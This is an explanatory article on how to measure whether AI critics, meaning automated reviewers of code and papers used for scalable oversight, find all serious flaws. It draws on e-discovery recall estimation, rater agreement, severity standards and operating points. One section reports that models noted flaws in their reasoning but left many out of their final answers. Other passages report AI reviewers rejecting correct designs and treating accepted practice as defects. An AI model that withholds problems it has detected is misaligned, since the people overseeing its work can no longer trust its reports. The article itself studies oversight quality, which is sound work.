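# Measuring Whether AI Critics Find All Serious Flaws

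## What AI critics do and why missed flaws are hard to count

An AI critic is an AI model that reports flaws in a piece of work, such as an answer, a code change or a scientific paper. Software companies use critics to review code before it goes live, and AI developers use them to help people judge the output of other models. A critic can report a flaw that does not exist or miss one that does. People can measure false reports by examining what the critic wrote. Misses are much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the flaws the critic should have found. People can still estimate the number of misses, for instance by planting flaws on purpose or rechecking a random sample of the work the critic passed. Many of the methods come from fields that faced the same problem before AI critics existed, especially document review in lawsuits.

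### The critic's place in scalable oversight

AI critics are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes this difficult. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

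There is decent evidence for the volume problem, at least in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

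Critique is one of several ways to make human attention go further. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside debate, in which two models argue a question in front of a judge, and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model must write solutions that a weaker one can check. Critique is probably the simplest of these. A model points out a possible problem, and a person decides whether it is real. The hope is that judging a flaw is easier than finding one, so even an imperfect critic is useful. Some support comes from a related setting, in which Bowman and colleagues let people work on hard questions with an unreliable chat assistant. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it.

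The standard example of a critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It takes a question and an answer, typically Python code, and returns comments, each about a passage it quotes from the answer. In the paper's tests, it caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did.

Critics have since moved into daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI critic that can search a whole code repository and run the code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on the company's model Claude reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains. (Bodkin and colleagues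 know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so they presumably do not count code critics of this kind.)

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a critic reviews 100 items, each a single piece of work, and somebody already knows every flaw in them. Only serious flaws count, meaning those that meet a severity standard the evaluators wrote down before they started. The critic reports one serious flaw in each of 15 items and passes the other 85.

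| | Item contains a serious flaw | Item contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reports a serious flaw | 12 true positives | 3 false positives | 15 |
| Critic reports none | 8 false negatives | 77 true negatives | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A true positive is an item in which the critic reports a serious flaw that is really there. In a false positive the report is wrong and the item is sound. A false negative is an item that the critic passed although it contains a serious flaw, and a true negative is a sound item that the critic passed. Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts gives these measures:

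- Precision, the share of the critic's reports that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 12/15 = 80%.
- Item-level recall, the share of seriously flawed items in which the critic reports a real serious flaw: TP / (TP + FN) = 12/20 = 60%.
- Prevalence, the share of all items that contain a serious flaw: (TP + FN) / all items = 20/100 = 20%.
- Elusion, the share of passed items that contain a serious flaw: FN / (FN + TN) = 8/85, or about 9%.

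All of this is standard in information retrieval, the study of search systems. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) gives the same formulas for precision, recall and elusion, with relevant documents in place of the table's seriously flawed items.

In document search, people usually treat a document as either relevant or not, but a single code change can contain three serious flaws, of which the critic finds one. Strict recall is the share of all serious flaws that the critic reports, which is one in three for that change. Under item-level recall, the critic gets full credit for finding any one of them. Item-level recall is easier to work with because people can count sound items but cannot count flaws that are not there. For the same reason, prevalence and elusion make sense only for items.

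Elusion is low when a critic is good, but it is also low when flaws are rare, so low elusion alone doesn't show that a critic misses few of the flaws. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives the example of a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant and a search that returns nothing. The search has an elusion of 1% and a recall of zero. Multiplying elusion by the number of passed items gives the number of misses, which can be compared with the number of finds to get recall. In the table, there are 8 misses and 12 finds.

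### What remains when nobody knows every flaw

In practice, nobody has the complete list of flaws. People can still check the critic's 15 reports and find that 12 are right, so precision is 80% as before. Checking can be hard, and McAleese and colleagues expected that reviewers might struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims. But reviewers can at least see the claims, and the effort grows only with the number of reports.

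The 85 passed items are now a single undivided pile. Nobody knows how many are false negatives and how many are true negatives, and the formula for recall has a hole in its denominator:

item-level recall = 12 / (12 + ?)

If the pile contains no serious flaws, recall is 100%. Recall falls to 86% with 2 flawed items, 23% with 40, and 12% if all 85 are flawed. Precision is 80% in every case.

People could count the missed flaws by checking all 85 passed items, but that would require the labor the critic was meant to save. It would also be harder than checking the critic's reports, because the reader would have to find each flaw without a comment pointing to it. McAleese and colleagues did ask people to rate whether a critique was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe issue, and they describe this rating as similar to recall. But they also expected that raters might struggle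 to spot important issues that a critique missed, which was one reason they paid people to insert bugs, giving the raters a known flaw to look for.

### Why the missing number matters

People act on the many items that a critic passes. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that the company's cloud coding agent wrote on its own, so nearly two-thirds get no comment. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the share of changes receiving substantive comments at Anthropic has risen from 16% to 54%, which still leaves almost half without them. People there also check a sample of the automated approvals. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

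The value of a clean review depends heavily on recall. In the table, an item picked at random has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and an item the critic has passed has about a 9% chance. If the critic had caught 19 of the 20 flawed items, with the same three false alarms, that second chance would be about 1%. A reader can't tell from a single clean review which of these critics produced it.

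Daily use does little to correct this, because most of the feedback it generates is about precision. OpenAI knows that code authors make changes in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments and that more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive, but a missed flaw produces no comment to react to. The company also accepted lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. This seems sensible, but it makes it more important to know what share of flaws the reviewer misses. The recall test that Trębacz and colleagues report covers only issues that people had already identified.

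Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to recall in real use. The company looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that its automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of them if it had read every change. This figure doesn't measure the reviewer's general recall. The bugs had already escaped the engineers who wrote the code, so they were probably harder to catch than average, which lowers the figure. The count also leaves out bugs that never caused a visible incident, and nobody knows whether including them would raise or lower the figure.

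Recall also doesn't measure which flaws a critic misses. A critic that finds 19 of 20 serious bugs has a recall of 95%, but if the one it misses exposes every customer's data, its owner may reasonably consider the review a failure. Grossman and Cormack make a similar point about legal document review. Most of the relevant documents tend to resemble each other and may be only marginally important, while a small minority can be both unusual and very important. They consider a review that systematically misses that minority deficient, whatever its estimated recall.

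### The same problem in lawsuits

In US civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. E-discovery is this process applied to email and other electronic records, which are often far too numerous to read. Lawyers therefore use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a model ranks or selects the documents that people look at, or sometimes labels them outright. The excluded documents form a "null set" or "discard pile", which corresponds to a critic's passed items. The law sets no minimum recall. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, an attorney who signs a response certifies that, to the best of their belief formed after "a reasonable inquiry", it complies with the rules. Courts can be deferential. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, report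 that in July 2026 a federal magistrate judge declined to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for its AI document review, because the plaintiffs had not pointed to a specific deficiency. Even so, a party may have to defend its process against an opponent who cannot see the discarded documents. That defense requires more than evidence that one search method beats another, which is all that much search research aims to show. Oard and Webber explain that e-discovery needs absolute measures of how complete a particular search was, so the field has put a lot of work into estimating recall from samples.

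People searching for documents can greatly overestimate how many of the relevant ones they have found. In a 1985 study that Grossman and Cormack recount, Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search a document collection about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Across 51 requests, average recall was only 20%, or about four relevant documents missed for each one found. Average precision was 79%, so most of the results the searchers saw were relevant. In a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly, most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%. Users of AI critics may not misjudge recall by as much, but they also see a set of mostly correct finds and can wrongly infer from it that the critic found most of the flaws.

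### An example collection of 10,000 code changes

The calculations in later sections use an invented example. A company has 10,000 code changes written by AI. Its critic flags 1,200 of them as containing a serious flaw and passes the other 8,800. People examine the flagged changes and confirm that the critic reported a real serious flaw in 600 of them. If each flagged change counts as one report, precision is 600/1,200, or 50%.

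Most of the flawed changes that the critic missed are presumably among the 8,800 it passed. Some may be among the 600 it flagged with a report that turned out to be wrong, since a change that draws a false alarm about one line can have a real flaw in another. Item-level recall is 100% if none of these 9,400 changes contains a serious flaw and 6% if all of them do, and the company's records so far are consistent with either figure.

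Fairly small differences in elusion, the share of passed changes that contain a serious flaw, make a large difference to recall. Leaving aside the wrongly flagged changes, if elusion is 1%, the critic has missed 88 flawed changes and its recall is 600/688, or 87%. If elusion is 5%, it has missed 440 and its recall is 58%.

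## Deciding what counts as a flaw, as serious and as found

Recall figures like 87% or 58% assume that people can say which code changes contain a serious flaw and whether the critic reported it. In e-discovery, lawyers argue about whether an email is relevant, but they can number the emails, draw some at random and label each one. Reviewers can't number flaws this way, which is probably the main obstacle to borrowing e-discovery's methods for AI critics. They have to find a flaw before they can list it, and one reviewer may list as a single flaw what another lists as four. Some flaws, such as a missing password check, have no location in the code.

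In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) accept that the number of flaws in a manuscript cannot be observed. For 600 machine-learning papers, they instead made a list of flaws by merging the criticisms from human and AI reviewers that a language model judged valid. Human reviewers found 31% of the critical flaws on this list and 25% of the minor ones. The list omits any flaw that every reviewer missed, so the true figures are presumably lower.

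Researchers often leave omissions out of the flaws they count. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, plant only objective errors with a definite location, and they acknowledge that this excludes problems such as missing controls. But Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, includes missing functionality among the planted errors. Claims that something is missing are also harder to check than other criticisms, because the checker has to read the whole item and not just the passage the critic quotes. AI critics sometimes make such claims wrongly. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate nearly 3,000 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the scientists' 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 37 were complaints that the AI had called something missing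 when the paper contained it.

### Counting items, flaws or passages

The item, here a whole answer, is the easiest unit to borrow from e-discovery, but item-level recall counts an answer as found even if the critic reports only some of its flaws. Suppose 100 answers each contain three serious flaws. Critic A reports one of the three in every answer. Critic B reports all three in 33 answers and nothing in the other 67.

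| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported | 100 of 300 | 99 of 300 |
| Flaw-level recall | 33% | 33% |
| Item-level recall | 100% | 33% |
| Answers with every serious flaw found | 0% | 33% |

If authors fix only the flaws the critic names, critic B is more useful, because 33 of its answers end up with no serious flaws, while all 100 of critic A's still contain two. If a single reported flaw leads to a thorough check of the whole answer, critic A is much better. Neither recall figure alone is enough to show which critic is more useful, so it seems worth reporting both, along with the share of flawed items in which the critic found every serious flaw.

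Flaw-level recall also depends on how evaluators average it. Suppose a critic finds the only serious flaw in each of nine answers, but only one of the eleven serious flaws in a tenth. Pooling the flaws gives a recall of 10/20, or 50%, while averaging the recall for each answer gives 91%. Kim and colleagues average recall over the papers in their benchmark, which stops a few very flawed papers from dominating the result but can hide poor performance on those papers.

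It is harder to decide where one flaw ends and the next begins. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) defines a claim in a peer review as one problem that needs one fix. This rule is sensible but leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Gusev had a language model apply it to 218 reviews that people had already split into 1,930 criticisms. The model found more than one claim in 30% of the criticisms, and it listed about a third more claims per review than there were criticisms.

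Different rules for counting flaws can change recall a lot. A business plan might have a wrong growth rate and three forecasts calculated from it. A critic that reports only the growth rate has a recall of 100% if these errors count as one flaw and 25% if they count as four. Under the one-fix rule they are one flaw, since correcting the growth rate and recalculating repairs the forecasts. Evaluators could defend either count, but they need to choose a rule before they see the results and apply it to every critic.

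Another option is to divide each item into passages and ask whether each passage contains a serious flaw of a given type, such as a logic error or a security hole. Each combination of passage and flaw type is a cell in a grid, and evaluators can list and sample these cells much as they would documents. They assign a missing element to the passage where it should have appeared, or to an extra cell for the item as a whole. This method adapts document sampling and is not an established way to evaluate critics. It counts two logic errors in the same passage as one. McAleese and colleagues point out that complex real-world bugs can extend over many lines, so evaluators would need a rule for assigning such bugs to cells.

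Almost all the cells would also be empty. If each of the 10,000 code changes had 20 passages and reviewers looked for five types of error, there would be a million cells. If 1,000 of those contained a serious flaw, a random sample of 1,000 cells would include one flawed cell on average. It is usually better to sample whole items, and evaluators can also measure flaw-level recall on the items they check thoroughly.

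### Matching reports to known flaws

To measure flaw-level recall, evaluators compare the critique with a list of known flaws. They split the critique into separate claims, merge any duplicates, and decide for each flaw whether any claim counts as finding it.

Splitting a review into separate claims is fairly manageable. CriticGPT's reviews are already partly split, because each comment is attached to a quoted passage. A language model can split free-form reviews without losing much. In Gusev's study, 96.7% of the criticisms that people had marked had text quoted in at least one of the model's claims.

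Merging is less reliable. Gusev's model merges two claims only if they state the same problem in the same part of the paper. Of the pairs it merged, 84% matched the majority vote of three other models, and it found 78% of the pairs that the majority merged. No public dataset has human labels for this task, so nobody knows how often the majority is right. The measured overlap between reviews of the same paper ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, depending on which of the four models did both the splitting and the merging. That spread matters little when evaluators compare a critic with a fixed list of flaws, but it does matter for methods that infer hidden flaws from the overlap between reviewers.

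Failing to merge duplicate reports distorts precision more than recall. A critic that reports one real bug five times and one imaginary bug once has a precision of 5/6 without merging and 1/2 with it. Counting each flaw at most once is a simple safeguard for recall. Song does this and also matches each report to at most one planted error, so that a remark like "the error handling is weak" cannot count as finding three separate bugs.

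The hardest decision is whether a critic's claim describes the same problem as a known flaw. Similar wording is a poor guide. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person and an AI reviewer both noticed that a function would crash on malformed input, but a standard measure of shared phrases gave the pair of comments 0 out of 100.

Matching criticisms by location alone is too generous, because two reviewers can criticize the same thing for different reasons. One might fault Figure 2 for missing error bars and the other for its color scheme. Kim and colleagues found that three AI reviewers together addressed the same target as 83% of the human criticisms but made the same criticism as only 46%. Matching by location alone would have given the higher figure. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, uses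 a stricter rule. A comment matches outright only if it has the right file, a compatible type and a location within five lines of the right one. A language model judges the unclear cases and can give half credit.

The example of 10,000 code changes shows how much leniency can matter. At 1% elusion, the critic had 600 finds and 88 misses, for a recall of 87%. Now suppose that in 100 of the 600, the critic commented on the right lines but described the wrong problem, or wrote only that the code looked fragile. Those changes still contain a serious flaw, so under a strict rule they move from the finds to the misses:

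strict recall = 500 / (500 + 188) = 73%

Half credit for the doubtful cases would give 80%. The critic and the code are the same in all three calculations. A reasonable rule is to count a flaw as found if a competent author who read only the critic's comment would know where the flaw is and what is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard. They turned human review comments into tests that the code fails until someone fixes the problem, then gave the AI's review to a coding agent and counted a problem as found only if the agent's revised code passed. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. The AI reviewer noticed the limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test, although a language model judge had decided that the two comments raised the same concern. The test is a better measure of whether a review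 leads to the right repair. For recall, however, the AI reviewer should probably get credit because it reported the flaw. The method also limits which flaws evaluators can count, since only 234 of the original 1,313 human comments passed filtering and validation.

A claim that matches nothing on the human list may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 comments from four AI tools and judged 77 of them useful, even though each tool caught only a minority of the problems on that list. Evaluators who count every unmatched claim as false will therefore underestimate precision.

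Automated matchers also make plain mistakes, which favor critics that make more claims. Kim and colleagues tested their matcher, GPT-5.4, on 164 pairs of criticisms that people had labeled. It recognized 87.1% of the true matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of the non-matches. If a critic makes ten claims, none of which describes a particular flaw, and the matcher's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly credits the critic with that flaw is 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or 28%. With three claims the chance is 9%. A critic that makes more claims would therefore seem to have better recall even if it found no more flaws. Kim and colleagues adjust their results for both error rates using the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from medical screening, but the adjustment depends on the accuracy of the human labels.

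### Agreement between raters

People judge some of these questions more consistently than others. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether a critique pointed out a specified bug and whether it was comprehensive. The contractors agreed significantly more about the specified bug than about the other questions, probably because they had a description of the bug and only needed to look for it in the critique. To judge comprehensiveness, a rater has to review the code first, and two careful raters who notice different bugs can give the same critique opposite scores.

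The contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was a real, poorly rated response with no specified bug. They agreed significantly more when the code contained an inserted bug with a description. Specifying the flaws therefore makes recall figures more consistent, but only for the flaws specified. Contractors also typically overrated their own critiques, so the researchers did not let anyone rate their own in the final evaluation.

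Zubeldia and colleagues automated this kind of judgment. For each planted error, three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the review and a record of the error, then vote on whether the review detected it. The majority decides unless the vote splits or confidence is low, in which case a single judge reads the full paper and rules again. The three models were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 first-round verdicts. About 35% of cases still went to the judge, mostly because of low confidence rather than a split vote. The judge confirmed the majority in 92.3% of those cases and reversed 2.7% of all verdicts.

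This is good evidence that the procedure is consistent, but consistent judges can still be wrong. For example, all three models might wrongly agree that a vague remark about "issues with the derivation" counts as finding one flipped sign. The judge with the full paper is also less independent than it could be, because it is the same Anthropic model that has already voted. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that judges favor reviews by models from their own company, but they acknowledge that their test could not detect a preference that all three judges share.

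One of the researchers also made the same decisions by hand for one paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected. Those five are about one in nine of the 46 detections the panel credited, and rejecting them lowers the detection rate on that paper from 34.8% to 31.1%. This suggests that the panel may inflate recall, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one paper and one annotator, who may have been too strict.

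High agreement also seems to depend on having an answer key. For planted errors, the correlation between pairs of judges was 0.90 to 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). When a similar panel judged without a key whether complaints about unaltered papers were valid, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. People who recheck work that a critic has passed have no key either, so they will probably disagree more than the judges of planted errors did.

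### Setting the severity standard in advance

Because recall counts only serious flaws, the severity standard determines the denominator. Phan and colleagues report recall separately for critical flaws, such as methodological errors, and minor ones, such as typos. Zubeldia and colleagues grade their planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, which reflects how conspicuous an error is more than how much harm it does. A flipped sign in a small term counts as subtle, for example, but it could ruin a calculation that somebody relies on. The grades are also an imperfect scale of difficulty, since reviewers caught "subtle" typos more often than "clear" inconsistencies between a paper's methods and results.

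A scale based on consequences seems better for measuring recall. For code, evaluators might call a flaw serious if it would corrupt data in normal use or allow unauthorized access. They would also need worked examples and a rule for close calls.

Experts will still disagree, and severity is probably harder to agree on than correctness. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct but only 59.9% of the time on its significance, which they rated on a three-level scale. These percentages may exaggerate the gap, because most of the criticisms were correct and raters who usually answered "correct" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is low for both questions (0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance). Kim and colleagues prefer a measure that handles such lopsided data better,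 and it gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

Deciding what counts as a flaw is difficult partly because norms differ between fields. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 comments, was that the AI treated accepted practice as a defect. One AI reviewer faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The specialist replied that CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to share it. People who know what is normal in the field should set the severity standard.

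Evaluators should write down their standard for a serious flaw before they see the critic's output, because the way they classify borderline flaws can greatly change the measured recall. Suppose a set of answers contains 40 clearly serious flaws, of which the critic reports 30, and 60 borderline ones, of which it reports 12. Recall is 75% if the borderline flaws count as minor (30/40) and 42% if they count as serious (42/100). An evaluator who decides case by case after reading the critiques might count the 12 reported ones as serious and the 48 unreported ones as minor. Recall would then be 81% (42/52), higher than under either consistent standard.

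This can happen without any dishonesty. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT occasionally overstates how severe a problem is, and a borderline flaw can easily look worse next to an alarming comment than alone. So the people who grade the flaws should not know which ones the critic reported.

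## Flaws that a critic detects but does not report

A critic may fail to report a flaw because it did not notice it, or because it noticed the flaw and left it out. Both lower the critic's measured recall, but they need different remedies. A critic that does not notice flaws needs more ability, more time or more information about the work, while one that leaves them out may only need a different instruction.

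A critic's report doesn't show whether the critic failed to detect a flaw or detected it and left it out. The output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes a separate measurement on the model. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, makes the same point about its own subject.

Some models write out their reasoning before their final answer, and this text can reveal flaws that they detected but did not report. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave five such models flawed questions, such as one with an image that contradicts the text. The models identified the problem in their reasoning 47% of the time but in their final answers only 28% of the time. On average, 46% of the problems identified in the reasoning were missing from the answer. The five models detected problems at similar rates in their reasoning (42% to 51%), so they differed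 mainly in how often they reported the problems they had detected. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports a lower "critique suppression rate" of 27% for faulty requests to a recommendation system, although the rate was 73% when the request left out necessary information.

Nobody had asked these models for criticism, and a dedicated critic presumably leaves out fewer of the flaws it finds. But it can still notice a defect and accept the work anyway. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 AI-written code changes, 55 of which were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three effort levels, which control how much work it does before answering. The models accepted the change in 290 of the 495 reviews of wrong changes. They could have noticed a real defect in some of these reviews and judged it too minor, because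 their instructions were to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

In other cases, a critic examines the flawed part of the work and judges it to be fine. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes an instruction file for coding agents that referred to a directory that did not exist. A human reviewer objected, but an AI reviewer listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths. Telling the critic to report more of its suspicions would not help here, because it did not suspect that anything was wrong with the folder structure.

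### Why recall depends on the operating point

A critic's operating point is the setting that determines how readily it reports flaws, such as a confidence threshold or a limit on comments. For example, Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course for developers, suggests instructions that reserve the label "Important" for findings that would break behavior, leak data or breach a policy. The instructions also allow at most five minor findings, or "nits", per review. A serious flaw that the critic mistakes for a nit could go unreported if the review already has five nits.

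Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 code changes in the running example contain a serious flaw, and the company tries its critic at three settings:

| Instruction to the critic | Changes flagged | Flags confirmed | Precision | Item-level recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only near-certain flaws | 400 | 360 | 90% | 45% |
| Default | 1,200 | 600 | 50% | 75% |
| Report every suspicion | 4,000 | 720 | 18% | 90% |

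The critic's recall could be 45%, 75% or 90%, but each figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding precision. A competing critic with 60% recall is better than this one if its precision is 90% and worse if its precision is 50%.

A critic can catch nearly every flaw by objecting to almost everything it reviews. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Of their correct detections, 94% cited the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained only 41% of the buggy designs.

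Comparisons of real products can mislead in the same way. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested 12 combinations of review tool and model against 1,505 known review comments. Anthropic's Claude Code had a recall of 23–29% and a precision of 7–8% when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max. On Claude Opus 4.8, its recall was lower, at 13%, but its precision was higher, at 16%. On recall alone, Opus 4.8 looks worse at finding bugs than Opus 4.6.

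The explanation may be more innocent. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model has higher recall and precision than earlier ones in internal tests, but it also follows instructions such as "be conservative" more faithfully. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, then leave out those it judges to be below the stated bar. The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, and Anthropic has an interest in it being true.

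### The gap between discrimination and critique

Researchers tried to measure unreported knowledge well before models wrote out long reasoning. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared the same model's ability to write an answer (generation), judge whether an answer contains flaws (discrimination) and describe a flaw in words (critique). They trained the model on all three tasks jointly, so they expected any mistake it "knew about" in one role to be available in the others.

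An answer, a probability and a piece of text are hard to compare directly. The researchers therefore used the second and third abilities to choose between answers, and measured how good the chosen answers were:

1. For generation (G), they took a single answer from the model and measured its quality.
2. For discrimination (D), they sampled N answers to the same question and kept the one that the model rated least likely to contain a flaw.
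3. For critique (C), they sampled N answers and had the model criticize each one. A person judged whether each criticism was valid and how severe it was, and they kept the answer that came off best.

This is best-of-N selection, and the main results used N = 2. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and its two attempts at each question are independent. At least one attempt is correct 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so no method of choosing between them can exceed 84%. If choosing by discrimination gives 76% correct answers and choosing by critique gives 70%, the six-percentage-point gap means the model's ratings contain some information about which answers are bad that its written criticisms don't convey to a person.

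Selection has an advantage over measuring how often the discriminator is right. All the candidates answer the same question, so a discriminator gets no credit for recognizing which questions are hard.

Saunders and colleagues found that selecting answers by either discrimination or critique beat using a single answer, except when a model could not do the task at all. Discrimination worked better than critique on summarization and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. In summarization, the gap stayed roughly constant as models became more capable, which the researchers took as a sign that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. The models were far weaker than current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

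The gap is also a poor measure of how many flaws the model detects but does not report. A discriminator can succeed without finding any flaw, for instance by recognizing the style of a writer whose summaries are often bad, which makes the gap too large. Having a person check each criticism raises the critique measure and makes the gap smaller, because the model can try out a criticism it has little confidence in and benefit if the person confirms it. Saunders and colleagues call this the "search effect" and expected it to be small for larger models.

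OpenAI's later work on CriticGPT raised a more serious difficulty. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to predict whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can find. Perhaps writing comments on particular passages makes a model examine code differently than producing a single score does. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract the model's knowledge, and they left the gap to future work.

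### Making CriticGPT write longer critiques

The same paper introduced a way to change a critic's operating point without retraining it. Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) makes CriticGPT keep commenting when it might otherwise have stopped, then chooses among the resulting critiques. It works as follows:

1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation from the answer, which forces the model to pick out a passage and comment on it. The model writes four different continuations.
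2. A reward model, which McAleese and colleagues trained to predict people's overall ratings of critiques, scores the four. The program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each surviving critique and forces another quotation. The search runs for four rounds in total and produces 28 critiques.
4. The program selects the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

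A highlight is a quoted passage with a comment attached. The program multiplies a critique's number of highlights by the length modifier, adds the reward score, and picks the critique with the highest total. A higher modifier therefore lets more highlights make up for a lower reward score. Suppose critique A has two highlights and a reward score of 1.5, B has four and a score of 1.1, and C has five and a score of 0.7. With a modifier of 0, the program picks A. With 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.3 and 2.2, so it picks B. With 0.5, they are 2.5, 3.1 and 3.2, so it picks C.

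McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which gave critiques with two to five highlights on average. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. The researchers compared this to the trade-off between recall and precision, and they did not know which balance would be best for training other models. People working with CriticGPT got a better trade-off than the model alone did at any of these settings, partly because they often deleted its comments.

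Without FSBS, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs that people had found in real answers. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to less computing power in training and partly to CriticGPT being more conservative. It had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs in its training data. Still, the improvement with FSBS doesn't prove that CriticGPT had already detected the additional flaws, because each forced highlight also makes the model process the code again and may lead it to detect new ones.

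### How OpenAI's Codex reviewer decides what to report

The code reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex has a more explicit rule for choosing an operating point. Trębacz and colleagues want findings that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A finding is worth reporting if this value is above zero. Writing p for the probability that the finding is correct, that happens when

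p > (verification cost + false-alarm cost) / (cost saved + false-alarm cost)

For example, suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a finding, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A security flaw that would take 600 minutes to clean up later is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than about 5% sure of it (30/620). For a small bug that would take 40 minutes, the reviewer must be more than 50% sure (30/60). A badly named variable that would waste five minutes is never worth reporting, even if the reviewer is certain. Trębacz and colleagues likewise think that technically correct comments about style can have negative value.

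With these values, the formula favors reporting fairly weak suspicions of serious flaws. The team's deliberate preference for precision makes sense if the trust that false alarms destroy is worth much more than the time they waste. If each false alarm destroyed trust worth 300 minutes, the threshold for the security flaw would rise from 5% to 34% (310/900). Nobody can measure that loss very well, and the team describes its balance as "an opinionated guess" and lets users change it through written instructions. In tests, the instructions ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain issues to sharing as many findings as possible, and recall rose as precision fell.

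OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. Unlike the deployed reviewer, these checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Recall measured for one is therefore weak evidence of recall for the other, even if both use the same underlying model.

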